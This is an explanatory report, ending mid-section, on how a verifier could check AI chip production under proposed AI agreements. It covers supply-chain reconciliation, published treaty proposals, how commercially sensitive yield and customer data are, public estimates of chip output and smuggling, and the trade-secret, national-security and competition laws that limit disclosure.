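# Commercial confidentiality and the verification of AI chip production

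## What would a verifier need to know about chip production?

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Data centres use them by the thousand, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Proposals to regulate advanced AI, by national law or by treaty, therefore often start from an account of how many chips the factories made, who received them, and whether any disappeared on the way to a data centre. The verifier is the body that checks this account, and may be a national agency, an international inspectorate or another state. It works from declarations, which are formal statements by a company or a state of what it made, held, shipped or received in a given period. It looks for diversion, the movement of chips or parts out of the declared supply chain to an undeclared or forbidden user.

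Chip companies treat much of what a verifier would want to see as trade secrets. The most sensitive figure is usually yield. A factory makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts it into single chips, called dies. Yield is the share of working dies on a wafer, or of working finished packages on a production line. Capacity allocation is how much of a factory's output the owner has promised to each customer, and product mix is how that output divides among different chips. A customer list names the buyers, usually with the quantities each has ordered. Companies guard this information because competitors and large buyers could use any of it in a negotiation.

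### From design to data centre

Chip production begins with a designer, which draws the circuits and usually owns no factory. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. The designer sends its layout to a foundry, a company that makes other companies' designs into chips on silicon wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. It prints their finest patterns with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

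A wafer spends months in the factory and comes out carrying a grid of identical dies. Electrical probes then test each die while it is still on the wafer. Whether a die passes depends partly on the product it is meant for, since a die with a few dead circuits may fail as one product but sell as a cheaper one.

Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor inside the package. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A packaging firm, which US rules call an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, joins processor dies and memory stacks into a finished chip and tests it. The leading packaging method for frontier accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Server manufacturers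 then mount the accelerators on boards, fit the boards into racks and ship the racks to data-centre operators.

The figures are scattered in the same way as the work:

| Step | Who does it | Figures they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other designers | Orders placed with each supplier, chips sold, customer list |
| Wafer fabrication and wafer test | TSMC and a few other foundries | Wafers started and finished, yield, capacity allocation, product mix |
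| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks made, stacks shipped to each buyer |
| Packaging and final test | TSMC, outside packaging firms | Dies and stacks received, packages started, failed and shipped |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers | Accelerators received, installed and returned, delivery addresses |

The designer comes closest to seeing the whole production chain for its own product. It often knows its own yield, because designers commonly buy whole wafers rather than working dies. It doesn't have this information about the foundry's other customers.

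Because so few companies make AI chips, they are an attractive target for monitoring. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential design for checking rules on AI training, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world able to make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the narrow supply chain an asset that governments should actively preserve, because new chips then enter the market from few sources. But concentration also makes it less useful to compare declarations of dies made with declarations of dies packaged. Where TSMC does both, the two declarations come from the same company, so their agreement proves little. The memory makers keep separate records, so their figures are more useful to a verifier.

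### The balance

Reconciliation means comparing what one stage of the supply chain says it shipped with what the next says it received and used. Within a single stage the comparison takes the form of a balance:

**inputs = good output + scrap + stock change + unexplained difference**

Inputs are whatever entered the stage during the period. Stock change is closing stock minus opening stock, including half-finished work, which is rarely small because a wafer takes months to process. Anything left over is the unexplained difference, which can be due to a counting error, a mislaid batch, theft or a false entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction to nuclear material accountancy, which inspectors use to track uranium and plutonium. The same kind of balance is central to nuclear accountancy.

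The figures in this example are invented. A foundry processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 60,000 dies. It declares a yield of 70 per cent, which gives 42,000 good dies and 18,000 scrapped ones. Each accelerator takes two dies and eight HBM stacks, so the packaging firm starts 21,000 packages and needs 168,000 stacks. Five per cent of the packages (1,050) fail the final test, and the remaining 19,950 accelerators go to the server makers. No company's stock changes. The foundry's balance is 60,000 = 42,000 + 18,000 + 0 + 0, and the figures at each later stage match those from the stage before.

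Now suppose the true yield was 75 per cent.

| | Declared, 70% yield | True, 75% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on 1,000 wafers | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Good dies | 42,000 | 45,000 |
| Scrapped dies | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Good dies sent to the declared packaging firm | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Good dies missing from the books | 0 | 3,000 |

The 3,000 missing dies are enough to start 1,500 accelerators. The declarations record them as scrap, so the unexplained difference is still zero. Reconciliation cannot detect the lie because the declarations are consistent with each other. To have a reason to doubt the declared yield of 70 per cent, the verifier needs either the true yield or independent evidence of it.

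If 5 per cent of the hidden packages also failed, 1,425 working accelerators would remain. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even if each of these hypothetical accelerators were only as powerful as one H100, their combined computing power would be 89 times that limit. Finding them afterwards would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most data centres of about 10,000 H100s that nobody has tried to hide, but that detection becomes much harder below that size.

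Other figures in the chain can help expose a false yield. The 1,500 hidden packages need 12,000 HBM stacks. If the three memory makers declare their shipments honestly, the diverter has to get those stacks without leaving a gap in the memory accounts. This is difficult, which is a good reason to start the count with memory as well as wafers. But the memory accounts would not expose a false failure rate declared one step later, at packaging. If the packaging firm declares that 5 per cent of packages failed when only 3 per cent did, it can record 420 working accelerators as rejects, along with their dies and memory, while every upstream figure is correct.

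The verifier could also ask to see the scrap. In the example, the foundry would then have to show 18,000 rejected dies when it has only 15,000. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, broken and defective chips already in declared data centres count as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. A similar rule for factory rejects would make both lies much harder to tell. It would also reveal the yield, because anyone who knows that 60,000 dies went in and 18,000 came out as scrap can calculate it.

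A verifier would also need to know the foundry's product mix, because foundries make other chips, such as phone processors, with some of the same processes. Suppose the foundry in the example ran 40 further wafers of accelerator dies and declared them as phone processors. At 70 per cent yield, they would give 1,680 good dies, enough for 840 accelerators, but the accelerator balance would not include them. The verifier would have to look beyond the AI product line to detect this, but inspecting every line would reveal the business of customers who have nothing to do with AI. The verifier would also need capacity allocations and customer lists, which show who was due to receive the output and therefore whose receipts to compare it with.

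### What published proposals ask of chipmakers

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, classified the measures in eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Seven of the proposals include a registry of where chips are, and six include some tracking of chip production. Three would send inspectors into chip factories, and two would cap how many chips the factories make.

A registry requires the least from the manufacturer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an AI chip, and that each chip carry a physical identifier from production onwards. According to the paper, how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. But a registry that begins with finished accelerators would not list the 3,000 dies in the example, because they went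 missing before being made into a product with a serial number.

Shavit would start earlier, with monitors counting chips at the production lines, perhaps using continuous video of key machines. A chain of custody would then record who holds the wafers and dies at each step, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. This record matters because the plants that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the foundries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would add random audits from factory to data centre. It argues that auditors need not check every chip or seller, because anyone planning a frontier training run has to divert a great many chips. This reasoning is sound for finished chips on a register but less reassuring for yield figures, because one false figure applies to thousands of dies.

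Inspection requires the most access to the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that inspectors determine how many chips a plant makes and what kind, and that they examine samples, during production if necessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes random visits to check that production lines are not making unregistered AI chips, as well as a register of chipmaking equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise starts upstream, with a register of the components needed to produce frontier chips.

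Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, combine most of these. Companies would register their plants with a central verifier and document every transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant has its declared capacity and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart rate such inspection as highly feasible within a year. They leave the details of production tracking to future work.

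An appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to addressing the problem of false declarations. Baker offers it as an illustration of what could be done, not as a recommendation. It considers a factory that reports its machines accurately but under-reports their output, and lists possible countermeasures: instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of manufacturing materials, and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the site.

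The first two methods would probably fail against the hypothetical foundry, because it did process 1,000 wafers and bought materials for 1,000. Only monitoring the exits might work, but the goods are small. The 3,000 dies amount to the silicon of 50 wafers, which would fit in two standard wafer carriers. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. The treaty allowed inspectors to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving a factory if they were large enough to carry a missile. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder, because their appearance reveals little about what they can do.

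Their own draft is the most demanding as written. Monitoring would cover the fabrication of memory and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Plants where tracking is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips. A council, at first only the United States and China, could limit total annual production, but the limit would mean little without a reliable production figure. The draft leaves the method for obtaining that figure to an annex that has not yet been written.

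All of this concerns known factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which favours checks at fabrication and a chain of custody after it, warns that secret production would make any account based on known chips misleading. It adds that a country has limited money and skilled labour, and whatever it spends on declared production it cannot spend on secret production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes the absence of hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips among its verification goals, though most of the report is about what known chips are doing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) sounds similar, but it examines whether anyone has tampered with a chip during manufacture, not how many chips there are.

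### What they say about secrecy

The proposals take confidentiality seriously, but mostly that of chip users. Baker and colleagues define it as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". Baker finds that negotiators of nuclear agreements were under pressure to protect commercial secrets, but when discussing AI deals mainly with chip users' data and software. The discussion of factories is limited to a brief caution that directly inspecting chipmaking machines might disrupt operations and raise stronger security concerns. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country examine chip designs under strict security. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty but judge them acceptable.

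Harack and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that would prove compliance may leave a state less secure. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, extends the point to companies, which fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and proposes methods for checking private data without revealing it. Harack applies these methods to AI models and the computations behind them. A foundry's yield is a different kind of secret because it is a single number, which a rival could remember after seeing it once.

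Koopmanschap and Barten call production monitoring feasible because so few companies matter, and they expect a regime of chip tracking, transfer controls and factory controls to be technically sufficient today. They did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions, which they say "may bind earlier than technical limits". Their verdict is therefore best read as a claim about engineering, which leaves open whether TSMC or SK Hynix would hand over the numbers, or on what terms.

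No AI treaty has yet required a government to work out what a verifier would need to know about chip production. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. None of these announced results requires chipmakers to declare their production. Chipmakers' existing reporting duties come from other sources, including export controls.

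## Why do chipmakers guard these figures, and how much is known anyway?

The damage a leaked production figure would do depends on what it measures, how old it is and who receives it. Outsiders can already estimate some of these figures. Many of the best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that works from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage.

### Who would gain from each figure

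Yield determines how much a working die costs, so a buyer can use it to bargain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the median price of a TSMC wafer in the 5-nanometre family at $17,500. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which it began selling in late 2024, use this family. Yields on such advanced processes are typically between 50 and 85 per cent, and lower for larger dies. For the 60-die wafer in the earlier example, the cost of a good die would be:

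| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafer price per good die |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | $583 |
| 60% | 36 | $486 |
| 75% | 45 | $389 |
| 85% | 51 | $343 |

Suppose a foundry sells working dies individually at $486 each. A buyer who believes the yield is 60 per cent will think the foundry is charging its ordinary wafer price of $17,500, divided among 36 good dies. If the buyer learns that the yield is really 75 per cent, it knows the foundry could charge $389 per die and still earn $17,500 per wafer. The buyer can then ask for $97 off each die, or $9.7 million on an order of 100,000.

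Memory makers have more to hide than foundries that sell whole wafers, because they sell finished stacks and the buyer doesn't see how many failed. But Nvidia's customers would gain little from knowing the yield of its dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A difference of $100 or $200 in the cost of the dies hardly matters at that price.

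A rival foundry that knew TSMC's yield could tell whether TSMC was struggling with a new process and, if so, approach its customers. An investor could predict TSMC's profit margin before it published its accounts. But yield figures can become outdated within a year as engineers fix problems. Blackwell needed a new version of CoWoS packaging, which had low yields at first. According to Epoch AI, a design change solved the problem by late 2024, and yields improved further during 2025.

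A customer list is most valuable when it includes quantities. A rival supplier could use it to decide which buyers to pursue and how large an offer to make, and customers could use it to learn about each other. Google and Amazon both rent out computing power and have their own AI chips made at TSMC, so each would like to know the size of the other's orders months before the machines are running. Nvidia's largest customers are hardly secret. The company has disclosed that its top four or five provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Those names will probably stay the same for years, but the quantities change with every order. Smaller buyers lose more from exposure, because nobody can guess their identities from Nvidia's accounts.

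Figures on capacity allocation were most valuable during the packaging shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98 per cent of all CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the next quarter, so any capacity promised to one of them was lost to the others. A rival designer that knew how much Nvidia had booked could calculate the maximum number of accelerators Nvidia could ship, and set its own prices accordingly. A memory maker could use the same figure to work out how many HBM stacks Nvidia had to buy, and hold out for a higher price.

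This advantage lasts only a few months. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, and the sale then appears in the designer's next accounts. TSMC also expanded its packaging lines quickly in 2025. From the second quarter the four designers used only 83 to 86 per cent of supply, so knowing who had booked what became less useful.

Product mix can reveal which chips a company has failed to sell. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers if exports were approved. A Chinese buyer who knew this could push for a discount, and Chinese officials could estimate what Nvidia stood to lose if they blocked the purchase. Before a launch, the mix would also show competitors that a new model was coming, and customers might delay orders for the old one. Nvidia has never published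 separate sales figures for the H100 and the H200, which has more memory. The mix stops being sensitive once a new generation takes over, which can happen quickly. Blackwell provided about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2025, and nearly 70 per cent of its data-centre compute revenue in the following one.

### Stolen know-how and exposed counts

Chipmakers' fear of theft is well founded, but the recent criminal case at TSMC was about how to make chips. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Taiwanese prosecutors had arrested six people for allegedly stealing TSMC's trade secrets. One was a former employee of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Taipei Times (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he had worked as an engineer at TSMC before joining Tokyo Electron's marketing department, and repeatedly asked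 two other people for TSMC secrets from mid-2023 to the first half of 2025. Tokyo Electron allegedly used the material to improve its etching machines, which carve patterns into wafers, to win orders for TSMC's new 2-nanometre process.

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced the former Tokyo Electron employee to ten years in prison and four other people to up to six years (Newsday). The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million ($4.8 million). The company says no confidential data was leaked (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*).

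Process know-how helps whoever receives it build something, but nobody could improve an etching machine by learning how many wafers TSMC finished last quarter. An inspector verifying production may see know-how when walking past the machines, while a declaration of wafers started and finished contains none. The Tokyo Electron case is therefore a strong argument for restricting what inspectors see inside a factory, but it gives little reason to refuse to declare output.

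Harm from exposed counts is harder to document, because a buyer who negotiates a lower price has no reason to explain how. Still, companies sometimes publish totals. In late 2025 Huang said Nvidia had sold four million accelerators of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, for $100 billion outside China. From this, anyone could calculate an average price of $25,000. Amazon has disclosed volumes of its Trainium2 chip, and the Chinese designer Cambricon reports how many units it made and sold across all its products in its 2025 annual report. Disclosing a total for past sales therefore seems to do little damage, at least when the company chooses the timing and leaves out the breakdown.

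### Who receives the figures

The harm from disclosing a customer list may depend on which government receives it. In 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for supply data, including inventories. Shen reported in *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others* that industry watchers in China feared the answers would help Washington choose targets for sanctions. They had reason to worry, because US sanctions had already led TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei. TSMC assured its customers that it would not reveal their information, according to Taiwan News.

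Taiwan's government has little reason to misuse TSMC's figures, since it is a major shareholder and loses money if TSMC does. The United States is friendly to Taiwan, but it is also home to Intel, which competes with TSMC, and to Nvidia and Apple, which buy from it. Any of these companies would benefit commercially if Washington leaked the figures to them. An international inspectorate would not buy or sell chips, but it would employ people from many countries, and a chipmaker would have to consider what the least friendly of those countries might do with the data.

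For a chipmaker, a rival state is the worst recipient of these figures. It could pass them to its own industry or use them to plan sanctions, and the chipmaker could expect little help from that state's courts. Yield figures would mainly help the state's foundries and chip buyers. Customer lists and capacity allocations would also help its security services, because they show which companies and programmes depend on which factory. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to protect the figures from the same governments that wanted them checked.

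### What outsiders can already work out

TSMC publishes its revenue from each process generation. In the last quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion. Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer and gets about 400,000 wafers. The price is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between about 364,000 and 471,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated 385,000. In each quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's count was 4 to 13 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's.

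Even an exact count of advanced wafers would reveal little about AI chip production, because AI chips used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2025. An error of 1 per cent in the total would equal about 10 per cent of the wafers used for AI. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined. Public data on factories don't separate AI chips from other advanced chips. The OECD's *The chip landscape* lists 48 factories that can make advanced logic chips, and 96 per cent of them make no other type, but this category includes phone processors as well as AI accelerators.

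Packaging and memory are better places to count AI chips because AI uses most of both. In 2025 the four designers took about 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity and 90 per cent of the HBM market by value. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but industry reports put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000 to 40,000 a year earlier. Micron put the 2025 HBM market at about $35 billion, and Goldman Sachs at $36 billion. Converting market value into a number of memory stacks requires a price for each generation of HBM, and those prices are also estimates.

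Epoch AI also counts finished accelerators, usually by dividing a designer's revenue by an estimated price. The results can be checked against Nvidia's disclosures. Through October 2025, Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwells, while Huang's figure was equivalent to 3 million, so the estimate was about 15 per cent too low. The Hopper estimate was closer, at 4.3 million against Nvidia's 4 million, but it is not an independent test. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that fixing a bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed total. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had been.

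Estimates for other designers have been much further off. In January 2026 Epoch AI wrote in its production data that it was relatively confident Amazon had shipped more than two million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. Two months later it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, based on Amazon's own disclosures. In January it also raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips, called TPUs, by 36 per cent, but its estimate of the number of units by only about 5 per cent, because it had changed its assumptions about product mix and newer TPUs are far more powerful. Most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

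Estimates of who owns the chips build on these sales figures. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI for a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million were traced to an owning company. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so these figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents too. This unit measures computing power, and one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Of the 4.5 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list as untraced, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

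Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which has TPUs made for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s, or a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now also uses customs records, and estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China.

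### Could public estimates reveal a diversion?

One per cent of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and 5 per cent was about a million. Smuggling is on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by then (90 per cent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3 per cent of the world total.

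Epoch AI based this estimate on indictments, investigative reporting and evidence about dealers in China's grey market. Better sales figures would not have revealed the smuggling, because in the largest cases the chips were first sold in the ordinary way. Nvidia recorded the revenue and the chips were counted in the world total before they were diverted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, so it presumably counts them under other owners. They could be hidden in the group of smaller and unknown owners, which holds 3.36 million H100-equivalents, at least three times the size of a 5 per cent diversion.

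A verifier would struggle to find a small number of missing chips by comparing public estimates of production and receipts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, with an interval from 580,000 to 797,000. A 5 per cent diversion would be 34,000 chips and a 1 per cent diversion about 7,000, both much smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate. An estimate of chips received would have its own error. If both estimates were accurate to within 15 per cent and their errors were independent, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 21 per cent (15 × √2). To detect a 5 per cent gap, each estimate would have to be accurate to within about 3.5 per cent, and to detect a 1 per cent gap, within about 0.7 per cent.

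Uncertainty about timing makes this harder. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer ten weeks before the accelerator ships, but considers eight to fourteen weeks possible. Because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, an error of one week in the delay changes the expected quantity by nearly 2 per cent, and an error of a month by 8 per cent. A verifier with only public data could mistake a slow month in packaging for a theft, or the reverse. More quarters of data would help with random errors but not with a wrong price or yield, which would distort every quarter in the same direction.

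A false yield declaration would be almost impossible for outsiders to detect, because they have to assume the yield. Epoch AI's typical range of 50 to 85 per cent includes both the declared 70 per cent and the true 75 per cent in the earlier example. A model that starts from revenue would also miss the stolen dies, because they would produce no declared revenue.

Comparing a single company's records can reveal much smaller gaps. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or around 0.5 per cent of the world total. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have been diverted. But the discrepancy gave investigators a specific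 company to question, which a global estimate could not have done. Finding it required a named customer's import and inventory figures, which chip companies prefer to keep private.

### Sensitivity, usefulness and publicity

The ratings below are rough judgements. All of them depend on how recent and detailed the figures are.

| Data | Commercial sensitivity | Value to a verifier | Public today |
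|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, by product | High while a process is new, lower once it matures | High, because good dies can otherwise pass as scrap | Only assumed ranges |
| Customer list with quantities | High, except for the names of the largest buyers | High, because it shows whose receipts to check | Largest buyers known, their shares estimated, many others unknown |
| Capacity allocation | High for coming quarters, low after the chips ship | Medium, because a booking doesn't prove production | Estimated shares of packaging and memory |
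| Product mix | High before a launch or when stock is unsold | High where a foundry also makes other advanced chips | TSMC's revenue by process, estimated sales by chip model |
| HBM stacks sent to each buyer | High, because they reveal orders and suppliers' shares | High, because memory makers keep separate records | Market size in dollars, no reliable count of stacks |
| A company's total past output | Low to medium | Medium, because it starts the balance but cannot locate a gap | Occasional disclosures, otherwise estimates that can be wrong by 15% or much more |

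## Which laws and contracts restrict disclosure?

A chipmaker may not be free to show a verifier its figures, even if it is willing to. Some of the information belongs to its customers, governments treat some of it as a national asset, and competition and securities law limit who may learn the rest and when. Several of these restrictions make an exception for disclosure that the law requires, so a chipmaker may be able to share much more with a verifier that can legally demand the figures than with one that can only ask for them.

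### Trade secrets

Under the U.S. Code, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. The definition covers business and financial information as well as engineering information, so a yield figure or a customer list can qualify. Taiwan, South Korea and China apply similar tests because the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property requires its members to protect such information.

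The current yield of a new product easily qualifies as a trade secret, but Nvidia's total Hopper sales do not, because Jensen Huang announced them. Working out a secret figure from public data is lawful, since the trade secret statute permits reverse engineering and independent derivation. Epoch AI's estimates would therefore not infringe anyone's rights even if they were exactly right.

A trade secret doesn't normally lose its protection when a government compels a company to hand it over. Protection ends when the secret becomes generally known, and keeping it in a confidential agency file doesn't make it generally known. US trade-secret law also exempts lawful activity by federal, state and local government, but not by foreign governments or international bodies. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage*, anyone who passes on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this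 will benefit a foreign government, faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

An international inspectorate could not easily rely on this law. It applies abroad only if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if part of the offence took place in the United States. It probably would not cover a foreign inspector who learned TSMC's yield in Taiwan and repeated it at home. Taiwan could try to prosecute under its own law, but international inspectors usually have immunity for their official acts, and the inspector's own government might have wanted the figure itself.

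### Confidentiality clauses

Designers, foundries and packaging firms normally sign confidentiality agreements before they exchange technical data. A typical agreement limits use of the information to the project and access to employees who need it. It usually protects the foundry's prices and process data as well as the designer's layouts, orders and forecasts. Yield depends on both the design and the process, so the designer and the foundry may each need the other's permission to disclose it. Contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing its customer's design file, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

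These agreements commonly allow a company to disclose what the law requires, provided that it warns its partner first and reveals no more than it has to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked companies to name the three largest customers for each product with a large order backlog. Responding was voluntary, so a foundry that named its customers could not have relied on this exception. The exception probably would have applied if the foundry had received a subpoena for the same list.

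The exception for legally required disclosure also depends on whose law requires it. A US subpoena binds Nvidia, but a contract between a Taiwanese foundry and a Malaysian packaging plant may allow disclosure only under orders from authorities with power over the disclosing company. A treaty usually binds governments, so it would not trigger the exception until each government had passed a law or issued an order binding its own companies.

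### National technology laws

South Korea restricts the export of some technologies, even by the companies that own them. The government's list of national core technologies includes the design and manufacture of advanced memory, so the restrictions affect SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three HBM makers. The government revised the list in early 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *The 49th Industrial Technology Protection Committee Meeting Held*. A company that wants to export a listed technology needs government approval if public money helped to develop it, and otherwise has to notify the government.

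South Korea's parliament tightened the law in December 2024. The authorities can now require a company to undergo an official determination of whether it holds national core technology, and to register if it does, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. The changes took effect on 22 July 2025 and raised the maximum fine for leaking such technology from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (nearly $5 million), as Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025) reports.

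The Korean law protects technical information needed to develop, make or use a product. A count of the HBM stacks that SK Hynix shipped to Nvidia probably falls outside it, because nobody could build a stack from that number. Yield figures are a harder case, especially if they show the loss at each process step. In 2018 Samsung fought the release of reports on working conditions in its chip plants, and a government panel found that the reports contained national core technology. The panel reasoned that an expert could infer the technology from details such as the process layout and the monthly use of each chemical. The following year parliament barred public bodies from disclosing information about national core technologies unless disclosure would do no harm to national security or the economy. Some of the proposals suggest checking a factory's output against its purchases of materials,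 which would require the same kind of data as the chemical figures in Samsung's reports.

Taiwan's equivalent is its National Security Act, which since 2022 has punished economic espionage involving "national core key technologies" with five to twelve years in prison. The first official list of these technologies, published in December 2023, included chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below. Prosecutors used this law in the TSMC case that led to the ten-year sentence. The offence is taking, using or leaking a trade secret without authorisation, so the law would not stop TSMC from disclosing its own figures. An employee who gave them to a foreign verifier without the company's approval could be convicted if a court accepted that a figure such as yield was a trade secret of the listed technology. A wafer count alone is unlikely to qualify.

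Chinese law restricts disclosure even when the company consents. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. The law also applies to foreign companies, including SK Hynix, which makes memory in Wuxi. Companies also need a security assessment before they export "important data", a category that regulators define sector by sector. The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers economic and technological matters, and the counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, extends to any data related to national security and interests.

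None of these Chinese laws mentions chip production figures, and ordinary totals are evidently not secret. Cambricon reports its unit sales, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, regularly publishes how many wafers it ships and how fully it uses its factories. SMIC doesn't say how many of those wafers carry AI chips. Officials could classify that number at any time, so a company would be unwise to give it to a foreign inspector.

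### Competition law

Competitors that know each other's output and spare capacity can raise prices without agreeing to do so. Each can see when the others lack the spare capacity to take its customers, and can quickly spot one that expands. Competition authorities have particular reason to watch the memory industry, because Samsung, Micron and Hynix (now SK Hynix) took part in a cartel that fixed the price of ordinary memory chips around 2000. Samsung and Hynix paid US fines of $300 million and $185 million, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating.

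US antitrust agencies used to offer a safe harbour for competitors that exchanged information. They wrote it in the 1990s for surveys of prices and costs in health care, but companies in other industries relied on it too. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic had to combine data from at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than 25 per cent of it. The Justice Department withdrew this policy in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. That September the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected data from competing meat processors and sold them reports, so using an intermediary does not rule out a lawsuit. HBM has only three producers, too few to have met the old standard anyway.

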